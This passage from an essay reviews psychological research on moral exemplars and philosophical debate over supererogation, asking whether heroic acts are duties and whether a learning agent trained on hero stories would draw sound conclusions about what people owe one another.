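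Lawrence Walker and Jeremy Frimer chose the exemplars for their 2007 study, *Moral Personality of Brave and Caring Exemplars*, from winners of Canadian honours. Half had won medals for bravery, and the other half had won an award for years of volunteering. The same honours system vets both awards, which makes the two groups easier to compare. Abigail Marsh, a psychologist at Georgetown University, studies people who have given a kidney to a stranger. Nobody has to nominate them, but hospitals screen them for physical and mental health, so they would probably look healthier than average even if altruism were unrelated to health.

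| Study | Exemplars | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Oliner and Oliner (1988) | 406 rescuers of Jews | 126 people who were not recognized rescuers, similar in age, sex, education and wartime location |
| Colby and Damon (1992) | 23 nominated Americans | None |
| Walker and Frimer (2007) | 25 winners of bravery medals and 25 of a caring award | 50 Canadians, matched on age, sex, education and ethnicity |
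| Marsh and colleagues (2014) | 19 people who gave a kidney to a stranger | 20 people who had not |

Whether the typical hero is a man or a woman can depend on which kinds of heroes are counted. In *The Heroism of Women and Men* (2004), Selwyn Becker and Alice Eagly compared the numbers of women and men among several kinds of heroes. Only about 9% of Carnegie medallists were women, but women were at least as well represented as men among Holocaust rescuers and living kidney donors. The Carnegie list favours people who are physically strong and happen to be near an emergency, so a learner that saw only that list would get a fairly skewed idea of who is good.

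### How far exemplars differ from other people

The Oliners found that about 59% of rescuers had Jewish friends before the war, compared with 34% of non-rescuers. Asked what values they had learned from their parents, 39% of rescuers mentioned that ethical obligations apply to all human beings, compared with 13% of bystanders, the non-rescuers who had done nothing to help Jews or the resistance. The Oliners concluded that rescuers felt responsible for a wider circle of people, a tendency they called extensivity.

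These differences between groups are large, but we can infer much less from them about any one person. The Oliners guessed that rescuers were less than half of one percent of the non-Jewish population under occupation. Suppose the share was half a percent and the two percentages above applied to everyone. Out of 100,000 people, 500 would be rescuers, and 195 of those would have learned the universal lesson at home. Of the other 99,500, about 12,900 would have learned it too. So only about 1.5% of the people who learned the lesson would have been rescuers, which is three times the rate in the whole population.

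*Neural and Cognitive Characteristics of Extraordinary Altruists* (2014), by Marsh's group, reported that kidney donors had a right amygdala about 8% larger on average than the comparison group's. The amygdala is a small region deep in the brain that is involved in recognizing fear. The donors' right amygdala also responded more strongly to frightened faces, and donors were better at recognizing fear. Earlier research on psychopathy had found roughly the opposite pattern. But the donor study's samples were small, and scans taken after the operation can't establish that the donors were like this before it.

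The group later checked whether kidney donors are typical of altruists in general. Shawn Rhoads and colleagues (2023), including Marsh, compared six kinds of altruists with ordinary people, among them heroic rescuers, bone marrow donors and aid workers. They estimated that fewer than one person in two million does any of these things. Three measures best distinguished the altruists:

- They scored higher on honesty and humility.
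- They felt less distress of their own when they saw someone else in trouble.
- Their generosity fell off less steeply as the recipient became more distant from them. Most people would give up a good deal of money for a close friend and very little for a stranger, and for the altruists the drop was smaller.

The researchers also asked two samples of ordinary adults to predict how altruists would differ, and neither got this pattern right. This affects what an agent could learn from stories, because most writing about heroes comes from people who, on this evidence, don't know what heroes are like.

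Paige Amormino and colleagues (2022), also in Marsh's group, compared the moral beliefs of 61 kidney donors with those of 58 similar people who had not donated. The donors cared more about harm and were more inclined to think we should help everyone impartially. But the two groups didn't differ in their basic values, and the donors put no more weight on fairness, loyalty or authority. The donors seem to be particularly concerned about suffering, rather than morally stricter or better in every respect.

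### One heroic character or several

Walker and Frimer tested this directly, using personality questionnaires, lists of goals and long interviews about people's lives. The caring exemplars were warmer and more nurturing than the brave ones. Both groups talked more than the comparison group about getting things done and being close to others, were more likely to tell stories in which something bad led to something good, and remembered more support and secure relationships in childhood.

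In a later paper, *Varieties of Moral Personality* (2010), Walker, Frimer and William Dunlop used a computer to sort award winners into groups by their personality scores. One group was warm and devoted to other people. Another was thoughtful, with more sophisticated moral reasoning. A third had fairly commonplace personalities, and most of them had won their awards for bravery. So the best evidence for an unusual character comes from people who have done good for decades rather than from people who did one brave thing.

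Colby and Damon's interviews are also evidence against a single type of moral exemplar. When they gave their exemplars a standard test of moral reasoning, the scores ranged widely, and about half were at the level typical of ordinary adults. The exemplars did share a sense that their moral goals conflicted little with what they wanted for themselves. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how unusual this is, since people who are happy in other kinds of work may say much the same about their jobs.

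Some philosophers and psychologists, known as situationists, doubt that character explains much and argue that whether people behave well depends mostly on their circumstances. In the best-known experiment, by John Darley and Daniel Batson in 1973, 40 theology students walked past a man slumped in a doorway. About 63% of those with plenty of time offered help, against 10% of those in a hurry. Walker (2023) discusses a 2012 study as a test of the situationist view. It compared winners of the Canadian caring award and a group of younger exemplars with matched ordinary people. The exemplars' personalities differed quite clearly from the others', mainly in their stronger motivation and more mature thinking about other people. Both sides could be right, since the theology students had a minute to decide and the award winners had spent years on their work.

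### What one brave act shows

A single heroic act shows less about a person than stories usually suggest. Carnegie seems to have understood this. In the Carnegie Hero Fund's *Deed of Trust*, he told the commissioners to give the medal for the act and to give heroes a fair trial "no matter what their antecedents", though he also let the commission stop paying anyone who didn't remain respectable. The philosopher Kyle Fruh titled his 2025 book on the subject *Moral Heroism without Virtue*. Oskar Schindler is the usual example. He saved more than a thousand Jews, but he was also a Nazi party member who came to Kraków to make money from the war, drank heavily and was unfaithful to his wife.

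A learner could wrongly conclude from Schindler's bribery and black-market deals that such conduct is generally acceptable, or from his heroism that anyone who does something magnificent must be good in every way. It might then expect the same goodness of people who do nothing magnificent.

### Selection and hindsight

For *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought* (2014), David Rand and Ziv Epstein collected published statements by 51 Carnegie medallists and asked 312 people to rate how intuitive or deliberate each decision sounded. The raters judged most of the decisions to be quick and intuitive, even when the hero seemed to have had time to think. Their ratings were similar for a set of sample statements about decisions people had made on instinct. A Carnegie Hero Fund leaflet (2024) quotes Carnegie making a similar point, that "heroic action is impulsive".

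The study shows how heroes describe their decisions, but it can't show that acting on impulse makes people more heroic, because it had no non-heroes to compare them with. The interviews leave out people who thought about the risk and decided not to go in, as well as people who jumped in without thinking and turned out not to be needed. They also leave out heroes who died, and the Carnegie Hero Fund gives about 20% of its medals posthumously. The medallists who did speak mostly did so to journalists after the event, often after a happy ending, and "I just acted" is a more modest and socially acceptable thing to say than "I worked out the odds for a while."

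A quick decision can also depend on a lot of earlier learning. In CBS News' *New Jersey man awarded heroism medal remembers saving girl's life* (2026), the 73-year-old medallist Frank LaFerrara describes seeing a girl in a rip current and saying "I got to go." But he had taken a lifeguard course fifty years earlier, noticed that she wasn't trying to swim out of the current, and knew to bring her in parallel to the shore. Someone who couldn't swim well and acted on the same impulse would have needed rescuing too.

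Memory creates a similar problem for the other studies. The Oliners interviewed rescuers about forty years after the war, when most of them knew that history had vindicated them. Someone honored for a rescue has good reason to remember a childhood that explains it. The comparison groups are of limited help, because bystanders have their own reasons to misremember. Brain scans and tests of generosity are less vulnerable to this problem, although becoming a donor may change how people see themselves and therefore how they play a game about giving money away.

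### Whether most people could do it

The commission's chair reports that medallists invariably claim to have done nothing that other people wouldn't do, but disagrees, writing that "Inaction in that moment is the norm". The chair has read thousands of files, but they are about people who acted, so they aren't strong evidence about everyone else.

Evidence suggests that ordinary people quite often help. *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), by Richard Philpot and colleagues, studied security camera footage of 219 public arguments and fights in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and usually several did. Most of what they did was fairly modest, such as stepping between people, pulling someone away or calming them down, rather than a dangerous rescue. This suggests that a crowd can usually manage the minimum that morality requires.

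The most encouraging evidence about real heroism comes from the Oliners' data. Two-thirds of the rescuers first helped because someone asked them to. Federico Varese and Meir Yaish reanalysed the interviews in *The Importance of Being Asked* (2000) and found that a request had a strong effect on whether people helped, even after they allowed for other differences. Nearly everyone in the sample who was asked said yes, partly because about three-quarters of the sample were rescuers and people in hiding presumably asked those who looked likely to agree. Still, the finding suggests that quite a few non-rescuers were never asked.

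The research supports a limited version of the claim that heroism is attainable. People with ordinary personalities have done heroic things, and no particular character seems to be necessary, at least for a single act. Nobody has shown that most people would do the same, and the evidence on lifelong exemplars suggests that most wouldn't keep it up. How attainable heroism is also depends heavily on the act. Most healthy adults are physically able to give a kidney, and Allan Massie and colleagues (2024) found that fewer than one American donor in 10,000 had died from the operation in recent years. Fewer people could swim into a rip current to rescue someone, and the risk is greater.

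Even if most people could attempt a rescue, they might not have a duty to. The usual reason for excusing the diver was the risk to her life, and capable, willing people face that risk too. In July 2025 Anderson Chase Childers, 38, was on a South Carolina beach with his wife and three children when a strong current caught several swimmers. There were no lifeguards nearby, so he ran in. All the swimmers got back to shore safely, but he drowned. Laskow, who has spent years giving out these medals, writes that the commission doesn't want to encourage people to undertake risky rescues "willy-nilly". An agent that read only the medal citations and told everyone on the beach to go in would be giving advice that the commission is careful not to give.

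## Whether any good act is more than duty requires

The Carnegie commission assumes in its rules that a bystander has no duty to attempt a risky rescue. If that is wrong, an agent that tells a strong swimmer to attempt one is right about her duty, however harsh it sounds, and its standard is not inflated. Quite a few philosophers and theologians would agree with the agent.

### Urmson's soldier and doctor

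Urmson's counterexamples to the older threefold scheme include the soldier on the grenade and a doctor who volunteers to work in a plague-ridden city. Unlike the doctor who keeps treating patients he already has, the volunteer could have stayed home without anyone thinking the worse of him.

Neither the soldier nor the doctor does wrong, and calling their acts merely permitted would put them in the same class as throwing a rope with the left hand. The remaining option is to call the acts duties, but Urmson rejected this because we would then have to hold everyone else to the same standard. As Pybus summarizes his argument, we could not tell the other soldiers that they should have done the same, or reproach doctors who did not go to the city.

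Urmson's examples reflect his view that duty is the minimum people need from each other in order to live together. On this view, duties must be simple enough to put into rules, and others must be able to demand them like the payment of a debt. He also predicted that if a moral code demanded heroism, ordinary people would see that they could not live up to it and would begin to neglect the rest of the code, including the easy parts. Examples about soldiers cannot settle this prediction, because it is a claim about psychology.

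Thirty years later Urmson regretted having brought the word "supererogation" into moral philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he still thought heroic acts were not duties, but he had come to think that heroism, chivalry and ordinary considerateness were too different to share one category.

### Three statements that cannot all be true

The word comes from the Latin for paying out more than one owes. The Latin New Testament uses the verb in the parable of the Good Samaritan, who promises to repay an innkeeper for anything extra he spends. The idea sounds simple enough, but it leads to a puzzle at the river:

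- (1) Diving in is the morally best thing the woman on the bank can do.
- (2) People must do the morally best thing they can.
- (3) The woman does not have to dive in.

Philosophers call this the paradox of supererogation and the second statement the good-ought tie-up. The tie-up is appealing because if diving in is best, the reasons for it outweigh those against it, and it seems odd to say that someone may act against the balance of reasons.

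(1) is false in some cases. Kant suspected that vanity lay behind certain sacrifices, and a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total happiness they produce, will object if the hero loses more than the others gain. But the soldier gives up one life to save several, so the utilitarian objection doesn't apply to the grenade case. Anyone who accepts (1) has to reject or weaken (2) or (3).

### Those who think it is all duty

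The first people to deny that anyone could do more than their duty were arguing about money as well as morals. In the Gospel of Matthew, Jesus tells a young man to keep the commandments, and adds that if he wants to be perfect he should sell what he has and give to the poor. Catholic theologians used this passage to distinguish precepts, which bind everyone, from counsels, such as poverty and chastity, which are better to follow but not sinful to ignore. They held that saints who followed the counsels earned more merit than they needed, and that the Church stored the surplus, which the Pope could use to remit other people's sins. The Church eventually did this in return for money.

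Luther and Calvin replied that no one, not even a saint, can do everything God requires, so no one can do more. They considered even martyrdom a duty.

Some philosophers deny on secular grounds that any act goes beyond duty. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore defined duty as the act that will produce more good than any alternative, which makes (2) true by definition. The title of Fred Feldman's *Doing the Best We Can* (1986) expresses a similar idea. Susan Hale argued in 1991 that acts thought to go beyond duty are really imperfect duties, meaning duties to pursue some end, such as helping others, that leave us a choice about when and how. Her account limits that choice. She saw no duty to oneself to take a pleasant holiday, so on her account someone who could send the money to relieve suffering has a duty to send it.

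In *Kantian Ethics and Supererogation* (1987), Marcia Baron likewise argued that a separate category of good acts beyond duty is unnecessary, because imperfect duties and attention to a person's character already serve its useful purposes. A recent paper by Fritts and Miller, *Must We Be Perfect?*, adds that none of the main ethical theories generates the category, that its support comes mostly from intuitions, and that a theory without it is simpler. Simplicity is a fairly weak reason here, since a theory that permitted walking past someone in need would also be simpler.

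Pybus relies less on theory and asks what we are doing when we praise a hero. If the praise is moral, she argues, it commits us to saying that people ought to be like the hero. In her view, someone who calls self-sacrifice the highest moral ideal but sees no obligation of any kind to pursue it is confused. Urmson had feared that this would oblige all of us to look for plague cities. Pybus answers that we praise the courage behind the act, and that everyone is obliged to have that courage but will show it in different acts. She thinks an agoraphobic who does an elderly neighbour's shopping is just as brave as the soldier.

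Her view is therefore more forgiving than it first appears. A man who is terrified of water and needs all his courage to go to the edge and throw the rope may have done everything she would ask of him. But she can turn heroism into a duty only if praising the diver commits me to being as brave as I possibly can. Praising him does commit me to trying to be braver, but it is much less clear that it commits me to more than that.

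### Duties with an exemption

A second group accepts that goodness and duty are connected but limits what duty requires. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argues that heroic acts would normally be duties "were it not for the loss or risk involved for the agent himself". People are exempt from the natural duty to help when the loss or risk is too great, and a hero helps anyway. This fits the river case well, since the dive is a duty when the water is waist-deep and stops being one when the current could kill her.

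Other versions put the limit elsewhere. David Richards, writing in the same year, thought that people drawing up a social contract would agree not to enforce heroism, because punishing those who failed would do more harm than good. He still considered the failure wrong and open to informal criticism. A view that goes back to Thomas Aquinas requires heroism only of people with unusual strength of character or a calling. This seems either to let people choose their own duties or to divide them into a moral aristocracy and everyone else.

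None of these accounts explains small kindnesses very well. Doing a neighbour a favour may require almost no sacrifice, so nobody can be exempted from it on the grounds of heavy loss, yet most of us don't think it wrong to decline.

### Wholly optional

David Heyd, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article and a 1982 book on the subject, thinks that exemptions fail to explain the value of going beyond duty. He imagines a world where every good act is a duty and everyone does their duty easily. People who deny that any act exceeds duty would find nothing missing there, and neither would those who rely on exemptions. Heyd thinks its inhabitants would have lost the freedom to give what nobody could demand of them, and with it one way of showing personal concern for someone. Forgiveness is one of his favourite examples. Someone who has been wronged is entitled to resent it,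 and giving up that resentment means something partly because she does not have to.

His best case is volunteering. Suppose a group needs one member for a very dangerous medical experiment, and it would be wrong to choose anybody, even by lot. If one member then volunteers, it is hard to see how doing so could have been her duty or anyone else's. Those who deny that any act goes beyond duty can reply that somebody who never volunteers for anything has a moral failing. That is true, but it doesn't mean she had to volunteer for this experiment.

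Heyd admits that his position, which locates the value of going beyond duty in free choice and concern for others, offers no easy way to say where duty ends and free choice begins. Those who think in terms of exemptions from duty can at least look at the sacrifices and risks involved to decide where duty stops.

### Testing the tie-up at the river

The good-ought tie-up gives the right answer about the rope. Throwing it is better than walking on, and the man has to throw it. The tie-up also works in a case by the philosopher Philippa Foot, in which you own a scarce drug that can save either Alex, an acquaintance who needs all of it, or five other people who each need a fifth. Most people think you have to save the five.

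It works less well when the person choosing would also bear the loss. Suppose the drug belongs to Alex, who can take it herself or give it to the five. Giving it away would save more lives, but few people think she must. The woman on the bank is in a similar position, though she would be risking her life rather than giving it up.

Heyd argues that "ought" is ambiguous. "You ought to see the Caravaggio exhibition" recommends something, while "you ought to attend the faculty meeting" may state a requirement. We also say that things ought to happen without meaning that a particular person has to bring them about. Whatever is best ought to be done in the recommending sense, and it would be good if somebody did it, but neither fact gives the woman a duty to do it.

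This is a fair reply to the tie-up as a slogan, but it doesn't settle the argument. The woman is alone on the bank, so if somebody ought to save the man, she is the one who ought to. "I would recommend saving him" is an odd thing to tell her when his life is at stake. We still need to know why such a strong reason isn't a requirement.

### Reasons that do not require

Horgan and Timmons (2010) argue that some reasons, which they call merit-conferring, make an act good and creditable without making it a duty. Their example is Olivia, whose neighbour Mary has lost her husband. Mary loves baseball and has no one to go with, and although Olivia doesn't care for the game, she thinks it would be nice to take her. The idea appeals to Olivia, but she doesn't feel it as a demand. If she hadn't called Mary and her own husband had asked why, she could have said that she just didn't feel like it, and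 this would not have been an excuse. Horgan and Timmons use the example against Hale, who took our need to excuse ourselves for not doing apparently optional good deeds as a sign that those deeds are duties.

The philosopher James Dreier extends the idea to risky rescues. On his view, reasons of justice create requirements, while reasons of beneficence, or helping people, only recommend. But a man who can save someone at no cost by throwing a rope has to throw it, even though doing so is beneficence if anything is. Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz, in *Supererogation and the Limits of Reasons*, treat costless rescues of this kind as a decisive objection. They conclude that a heroic act is optional because of its cost to the hero, and that the kind of reason in its favour has little to do with it.

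However, the theory does not easily account for what the hero stands to lose. If the danger is simply a strong reason against diving, it should make the dive less good as well as less of a duty, and then the hero has done nothing better than the man who stayed on the bank. The theory has to explain how the risk can excuse her from diving without making the dive any less admirable.

Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz give each option three scores. The favouring score measures how good a choice it is, the requiring score how strongly the reasons for it count towards making it a duty, and the justifying score how strongly they count towards making it permissible. An option is wrong if an alternative's requiring score is higher than the option's own justifying score. The tie-up amounts to assuming that an option's three scores are always equal. If diving in scores 10 on all three and staying on the bank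 scores 5 on all three, it is wrong to stay, because the requiring score for diving is higher than the justifying score for staying.

A problem by Joe Horton shows why the scores need to come apart. His own example is a collapsing building, but it works at the river too. Two children are in the water, there is no rope, and the woman can bring back both at no more risk than one. She may stay on the bank. She may save both. But if she swims out and deliberately leaves one child behind, she does wrong, although saving one child is surely no worse than saving none. These scores, which are the ones that Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz use for the building, give all the right answers:

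| | Stay on the bank | Save one child | Save both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Requiring | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Justifying | 15 | 5 | 10 |

Saving one child is wrong because it scores 5 and saving both scores 10. Saving neither is permissible because nothing scores higher than its 15. That 15 comes from the risk to her life, which justifies saving neither without making it a good choice. A single score cannot separate what is justified from what is good, because if low-scoring acts are the wrong ones, saving one child has to score below saving neither. An agent that maximizes reward has only a single score for each act, so it has the same problem.

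The scores run into trouble once throwing the rope is an option again. Walking on avoids the danger of the swim just as throwing the rope does, so it too seems to deserve 15, which would make it permissible. Muñoz answers elsewhere that justification is comparative. A person can have a powerful justification for doing nothing rather than giving up his arms to save a life, but none for doing nothing rather than saving somebody's hand without any sacrifice. Likewise, the walker can cite the current as his reason for not diving in, but not for leaving the rope on the ground.

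Thomas Hurka and Esther Shubert compare this sort of permission to friction, which cannot move an object but can stop other forces from moving it. Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz suspect that it comes from rights over our own bodies. The fact that my kidney is mine gives me no reason to keep it, but it helps explain why I may. Someone who denies that good acts can go beyond duty can fairly reply that this only names the permission he doubts. Still, the account shows how (2) could be false. The best act has to be a duty only if whatever justifies an alternative recommends it at least as strongly. In the river case, that assumption looks less secure than the judgment that the woman may stay where she is.

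### Wolf's moral saints and Paul Farmer

The tie-up also has consequences for whole lives. Someone who always did what it demands would be what Wolf (1982), in *Moral Saints*, calls a moral saint, a person "whose every action is as morally good as possible". Wolf begins by saying she is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are moral saints.

Wolf describes two kinds of moral saint. The Loving Saint is happy only in other people's happiness, while the Rational Saint gives up his own interests out of duty and feels the loss. Neither has time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve his backhand while there are people to help, and either could play golf only if the game secured a big donation to Oxfam. Wolf regards these as practical obstacles, but she thinks some traits, such as a sarcastic wit, are incompatible with sainthood in principle, because a saint has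 to look for the best in people. She finds the resulting person dull and bland. She concludes that we can judge what it would be good for a person to be from a point of view separate from morality, and that moral perfection is not a sensible aim from that point of view.

Robert Adams thought this was untrue to life. In *Saints* (1984), he pointed out that the people we first think of as saints fascinated almost everyone who dealt with them. *What Moral Saints Look Like* (Carbonell 2009) describes a modern example in detail, drawing on Tracy Kidder's 2003 book about Paul Farmer. Farmer, an American doctor who died in 2022, built a clinic in rural Haiti while he was a student at Harvard and later founded an organization that treats some of the poorest patients in the world. He took no salary, slept four hours a night and walked for hours to visit patients at home. He was also funny, gloomy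 and rude. He called his patients "the shafted" and told Kidder that one of his upcoming speeches was on why life sucks.

Carbonell also argues that Wolf's saint would be bad at being a saint. Unlimited patience with a corrupt official harms the people who need the medicine, and someone who had to think well of everybody would soon have to be insincere. Farmer got angry when anger was useful. Carbonell thinks people wanted to be around him largely because he was obsessed with the sick rather than with his own goodness.

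Farmer is good evidence that an extraordinarily moral person need not be bland, although he is only one man, described in an admiring book. He is weaker evidence against Wolf's main claim, because he doesn't quite meet her definition of a moral saint. He spent hundreds of dollars on vitamin drinks for one malnourished man, and gave a homeless alcoholic patient a gift-wrapped six-pack of beer for Christmas. The money could probably have done more good elsewhere. Carbonell counts these gestures in his favour, and most readers will agree. But by the tie-up, they are failures of duty, so some of what makes his life appealing also keeps it from being perfect by that standard.

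None of this directly refutes those who deny that any good act is more than duty requires, since a duty can be unattractive and still be a duty, but it does make their view harder to accept.

### What a learner would have right, and whom it should blame

If Heyd is right, a learner that treats heroism as a duty is mistaken, whereas on Rawls's view it has overlooked an exemption. The difference affects what the learner should say to the man who threw the rope and now cannot sleep. Telling him he is excused suggests that he fell short. On Heyd's view he did not, so the learner should tell him there is nothing to excuse.

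On the deniers' view, the learner is right that the woman had to dive, but it may be right only by luck, since it copied a protagonist. Its standard may even be too low, because a rescue story ends with the rescue, while duty as Moore understands it continues afterward. Farmer told Kidder that if he worked less hard, someone would die who didn't have to, and a utilitarian denier would say much the same to the diver the next morning. Pybus would correct the learner differently, by saying that duty requires the diver's courage but not her dive. A learner that sent a weak swimmer in after the diver would have taken the wrong lesson from the story.

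If we can fairly blame people for failing to do what is obligatory, then anyone who denies that a good act can exceed duty seems committed to blaming the man who threw a rope instead of diving in, and nearly everyone else. Few deniers are so severe. Pybus says that holding a moral view doesn't commit anyone to preaching it, and that we may sometimes excuse a loss of nerve, though not a lifetime of cowardice. Hale thinks that saints are right to regard their own conduct as a duty even though they cannot expect it of most people. For Luther and Calvin everyone falls short, including the diver, so nobody is well placed to look down on the man with the rope. A utilitarian can add that blaming is itself an act with consequences, and that blaming the man would be bad if it taught him that his rope had counted for nothing. Richards, who exempts people only from punishment, leaves more room for criticizing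 him than some of the deniers do.

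## Whether heroes show the rest of us what we owe

Even someone who accepts that good acts can go beyond duty might think that heroes are the right people to ask where duty stops. They have done things the rest of us only wonder about, and many of them say afterwards that they did no more than they had to. A learner could get from "the hero did it" to "we must do it" in three ways. It could believe what heroes say about their own acts, treat their lives as evidence of how much a person can bear to give up, or define duty by reference to heroes.

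### "I only did my duty"

John Weidner, a member of the Dutch resistance, helped Jews escape from the Nazis. The Gestapo beat him severely, and he narrowly escaped execution. When an interviewer asked whether he had done something extraordinarily good, he replied, "No. Absolutely not. I did my duty. That is all."

Philosophers call statements like his "heroic testimony." Carbonell (2012), in *The Ratcheting-Up Effect*, finds them throughout the literature on Holocaust rescuers and describes a persistent disparity in which observers think the act went beyond duty but the person who did it often doesn't. This would have surprised Urmson, who wrote that if his soldier had survived the grenade, only modesty so excessive that it looked false could have made him say he had just done his duty.

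A rescuer who dives in to save someone may say that it was her duty and, like many Carnegie medallists, that anyone would have done the same. Yet the gratitude and the medal suggest that nobody expected her to dive. Taken literally, her remarks imply that diving in is compulsory and that nearly everyone does it, so a man who threw a rope instead would be worse than nearly everyone. She doesn't mean that, and most listeners hear her declining praise, much as they hear "it was nothing" from a friend who has spent the weekend helping them move house. Chen (2025), in *What we can learn from extreme moral exemplars*, discusses the disparity between heroes' and other people's views of heroic acts as a puzzle for character education, where teachers hold up saints and heroes for pupils to emulate.

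The heroes' statements also differ more than the label suggests. Weidner used the word "duty". In 2007 Wesley Autrey jumped onto the New York subway tracks and got a fallen man into a gap as a train stopped above them. He told a reporter that he did what he felt was right, which someone could equally say of an act beyond duty. The civil rights activist Virginia Durr said of devoting her life to the cause that there were "no choices to make". She may have meant that she had a duty, or only that she could not imagine living differently.

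Some heroes who say they only did their duty are right, because they had already volunteered for it. Raoul Wallenberg, the Swede who saved Jews in wartime Hungary, said that he had taken on the mission himself and could never go back to Stockholm without knowing he had done everything possible. Urmson's volunteer in the plague city doesn't have to go, but once he has patients there, he must not abandon them. "I only did my duty" can therefore be true of his tenth week there, but not of his decision to go. A learner that missed this difference would conclude that everyone has a duty to volunteer.

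Weigel's *Supererogatory Duties and Caregiver Heroic Testimony* discusses nurses, who had a duty to look after the sick from the start. About 1,500 nurses worldwide had died of Covid-19 by late October 2020. Many objected when the public called them heroes, and one said she needed safe staffing, not a compliment. Weigel argues that in such cases "I only did my duty" is a protest against a label that draws attention away from the institutions that made the duty so dangerous. This reading doesn't fit the diver, since no employer sent her into the river. But a learner that took the nurses' words as evidence of how much danger nurses are obliged to face would be siding with the people they were complaining about.

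### The heroism paradox

Archer and Ridge begin with a hero they think is plainly mistaken about his duty. On 21 April 1945 Daniel Inouye, an American second lieutenant who later became a senator, led his platoon against a defended ridge in Italy. He crawled to within five yards of a machine gun, destroyed it with grenades, and then put a second one out of action. A sniper wounded him, but he kept going. When an exploding grenade shattered his right arm, he refused evacuation and went on directing his men. Sixty-five years later he spoke of "my job, my obligation and my mission to accomplish".

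Archer and Ridge compare Inouye with an imaginary counterpart, Wise Inouye, who does exactly the same things but knows that they went beyond his duty. Most of us wouldn't think Wise Inouye is the better man. Yet he has more moral wisdom, because he is right about what he had to do, and he doesn't seem to have less of any other virtue. If two people are equal in every virtue but one, the person with more of that one should be more virtuous overall. That would make Wise Inouye the better man, which contradicts our first judgment. This contradiction is the heroism paradox, and it is separate from the older paradox about whether the best act can be optional.

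Archer and Ridge reject the obvious way out, which is to say that Wise Inouye is smug. He needn't be, since he could avoid the subject for decades and admit the truth only when an interviewer pressed him. They also consider whether the real Inouye was unsure and assumed, out of caution, that he had a duty. But an honest man who was unsure would probably say so, and the exemplars Colby and Damon interviewed acted with striking certainty.

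Their own answer is that Inouye has more of a virtue they call moral depth than Wise Inouye does. He identified so closely with his regiment's goals that he could hardly distinguish them from his own. Someone in that state doesn't fully notice what he is giving up, which is what made his act optional. His mistake therefore comes from something good in him. They compare moral depth to loyalty, which can make people overlook their friends' faults. They think it also explains why heroes seldom hold others to their own standards, presumably because a hero can still see what somebody else would give up by doing the same.

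The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes mostly from people unlike Inouye. It consists of Colby and Damon's interviews and a later study by Jeremy Frimer and colleagues, who found that exemplars were more likely than a comparison group to have integrated their own interests with their moral ones. Neither team studied soldiers in a single battle. Inouye was also an officer with a mission, so at least part of what he called his obligation was real. His refusal of evacuation is a better example of mistaking an optional act for an obligation than his attack on the ridge is.

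According to Archer, some heroes may not be talking about duty at all. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a kind of necessity that comes from a person's character, which makes some options unthinkable. Rescuers told the Oliners that they "could not stand by", and many said they could never have forgiven themselves. On this reading, observers are right that the rescue was optional, but the rescuers still couldn't have done otherwise. This reading fits Durr well but Weidner rather badly.

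This reading raises a problem about sacrifice. If the diver could never have forgiven herself for staying on the bank, then staying would also have been a great loss to her, and perhaps diving was even better for her overall. If the loss involved is what excuses people from heroism, she may have had no excuse, in which case diving was her duty after all. Archer and Ridge resist this conclusion because a shattered arm is still a loss to someone devoted to his regiment. Whether or not they are right, the diver's words don't show that the man with the rope had a duty to dive. She may be wrong about her own duty, and if she is right, it is because of something about her that may not be true of him.

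### Heroes as authorities

Andrew Flescher argues in his dissertation, *Going Beyond the Call of Duty* (2000), that heroes and saints are credible authorities on what morality requires. He thinks we can trust them to describe their own acts correctly because they are more virtuous than the rest of us. Archer reports similar arguments by Susan Hale and Stephen Finlay, who think that heroes probably have more consistent moral judgement and better developed moral sensibilities than onlookers do. It also seems odd to hold someone up as a model of good conduct while saying that she doesn't understand her own duties.

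Archer and Dennis (2023), in *Exemplars and expertise*, reply that aesthetic exemplars, people we admire for their devotion to art or beauty, give similar testimony. Rilke, for example, told a young poet to ask himself whether he *had* to write and, if so, to build his whole life around it. If a hero's sense of compulsion is a reason to believe that morality demands a great deal of everyone, then a poet's should be a reason to believe the same of art. But few of us think that everyone who can write has a duty to write poems.

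Flescher could answer that nobody drowns when a poem goes unwritten. That difference may be a reason to think the diver had a duty, but the reason comes from the drowning man's situation, which we knew about before she said anything. What she says afterwards counts as evidence only if it adds something, and the comparison with art suggests that it adds rather little.

Anyone who treats heroes as authorities on duty also has to accept what they say about other people's duties, and many heroes would deny that they expected the same of everyone in their place. A consistent follower of Flescher should therefore believe the diver both when she says that she had to go in and when she says that the man with the rope didn't. Flescher's later work allows for this. As Archer describes it, heroes have an expanded sense of responsibility and so face more demanding duties, while the rest of us have a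 duty to improve our characters until we face those demanding duties too.

Flescher's criticism of ordinary people is thus about whole lives. He thinks that someone who repeatedly fails to go beyond duty shows faults of character for which we can blame him. So he doesn't criticize the man who threw the rope and stayed on the bank that afternoon, but he might criticize him at eighty if the man had never done more than he had to. We can't tell from a story about one afternoon whether he is that sort of man.

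### The ratcheting-up effect

Carbonell takes heroes seriously without taking them literally. She allows that they may be wrong about their own duties, and argues that their lives can increase ours anyway. By "moral saints" she means people with a more or less ordinary psychology who devote their lives to a moral project at real cost to themselves. Her examples are Paul Farmer and Susan Tom, a single mother in California who adopted more than a dozen children, all with serious illnesses or disabilities. Tom had no savings and no time for a job or a personal life, and her household was nevertheless full of laughter. Carbonell's argument has three premises:

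- (1) Moral obligation is basically about what we can reasonably demand of each other.
- (2) We can't reasonably demand something of a person if it would be reasonable for her to believe that it involves too much sacrifice.
- (3) Learning about moral saints can change what it is reasonable to believe about how much sacrifice something involves.
- Therefore (4) learning about moral saints can increase what a person is obliged to do, by removing something that would have defeated the obligation.

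The second premise combines two limits on duty. First, duty never requires unreasonable sacrifice. Carbonell measures sacrifice by what a person really loses, in terms other people could recognize as important, so a passion for milkshakes doesn't excuse anyone from saving a life. Second, we can have a duty only if it would be reasonable for us to believe we have it. Her example is second-hand smoke. Nobody in 1650 had evidence that it was harmful, so she thinks it would be wrong to say parents then had a duty not to smoke around their children.

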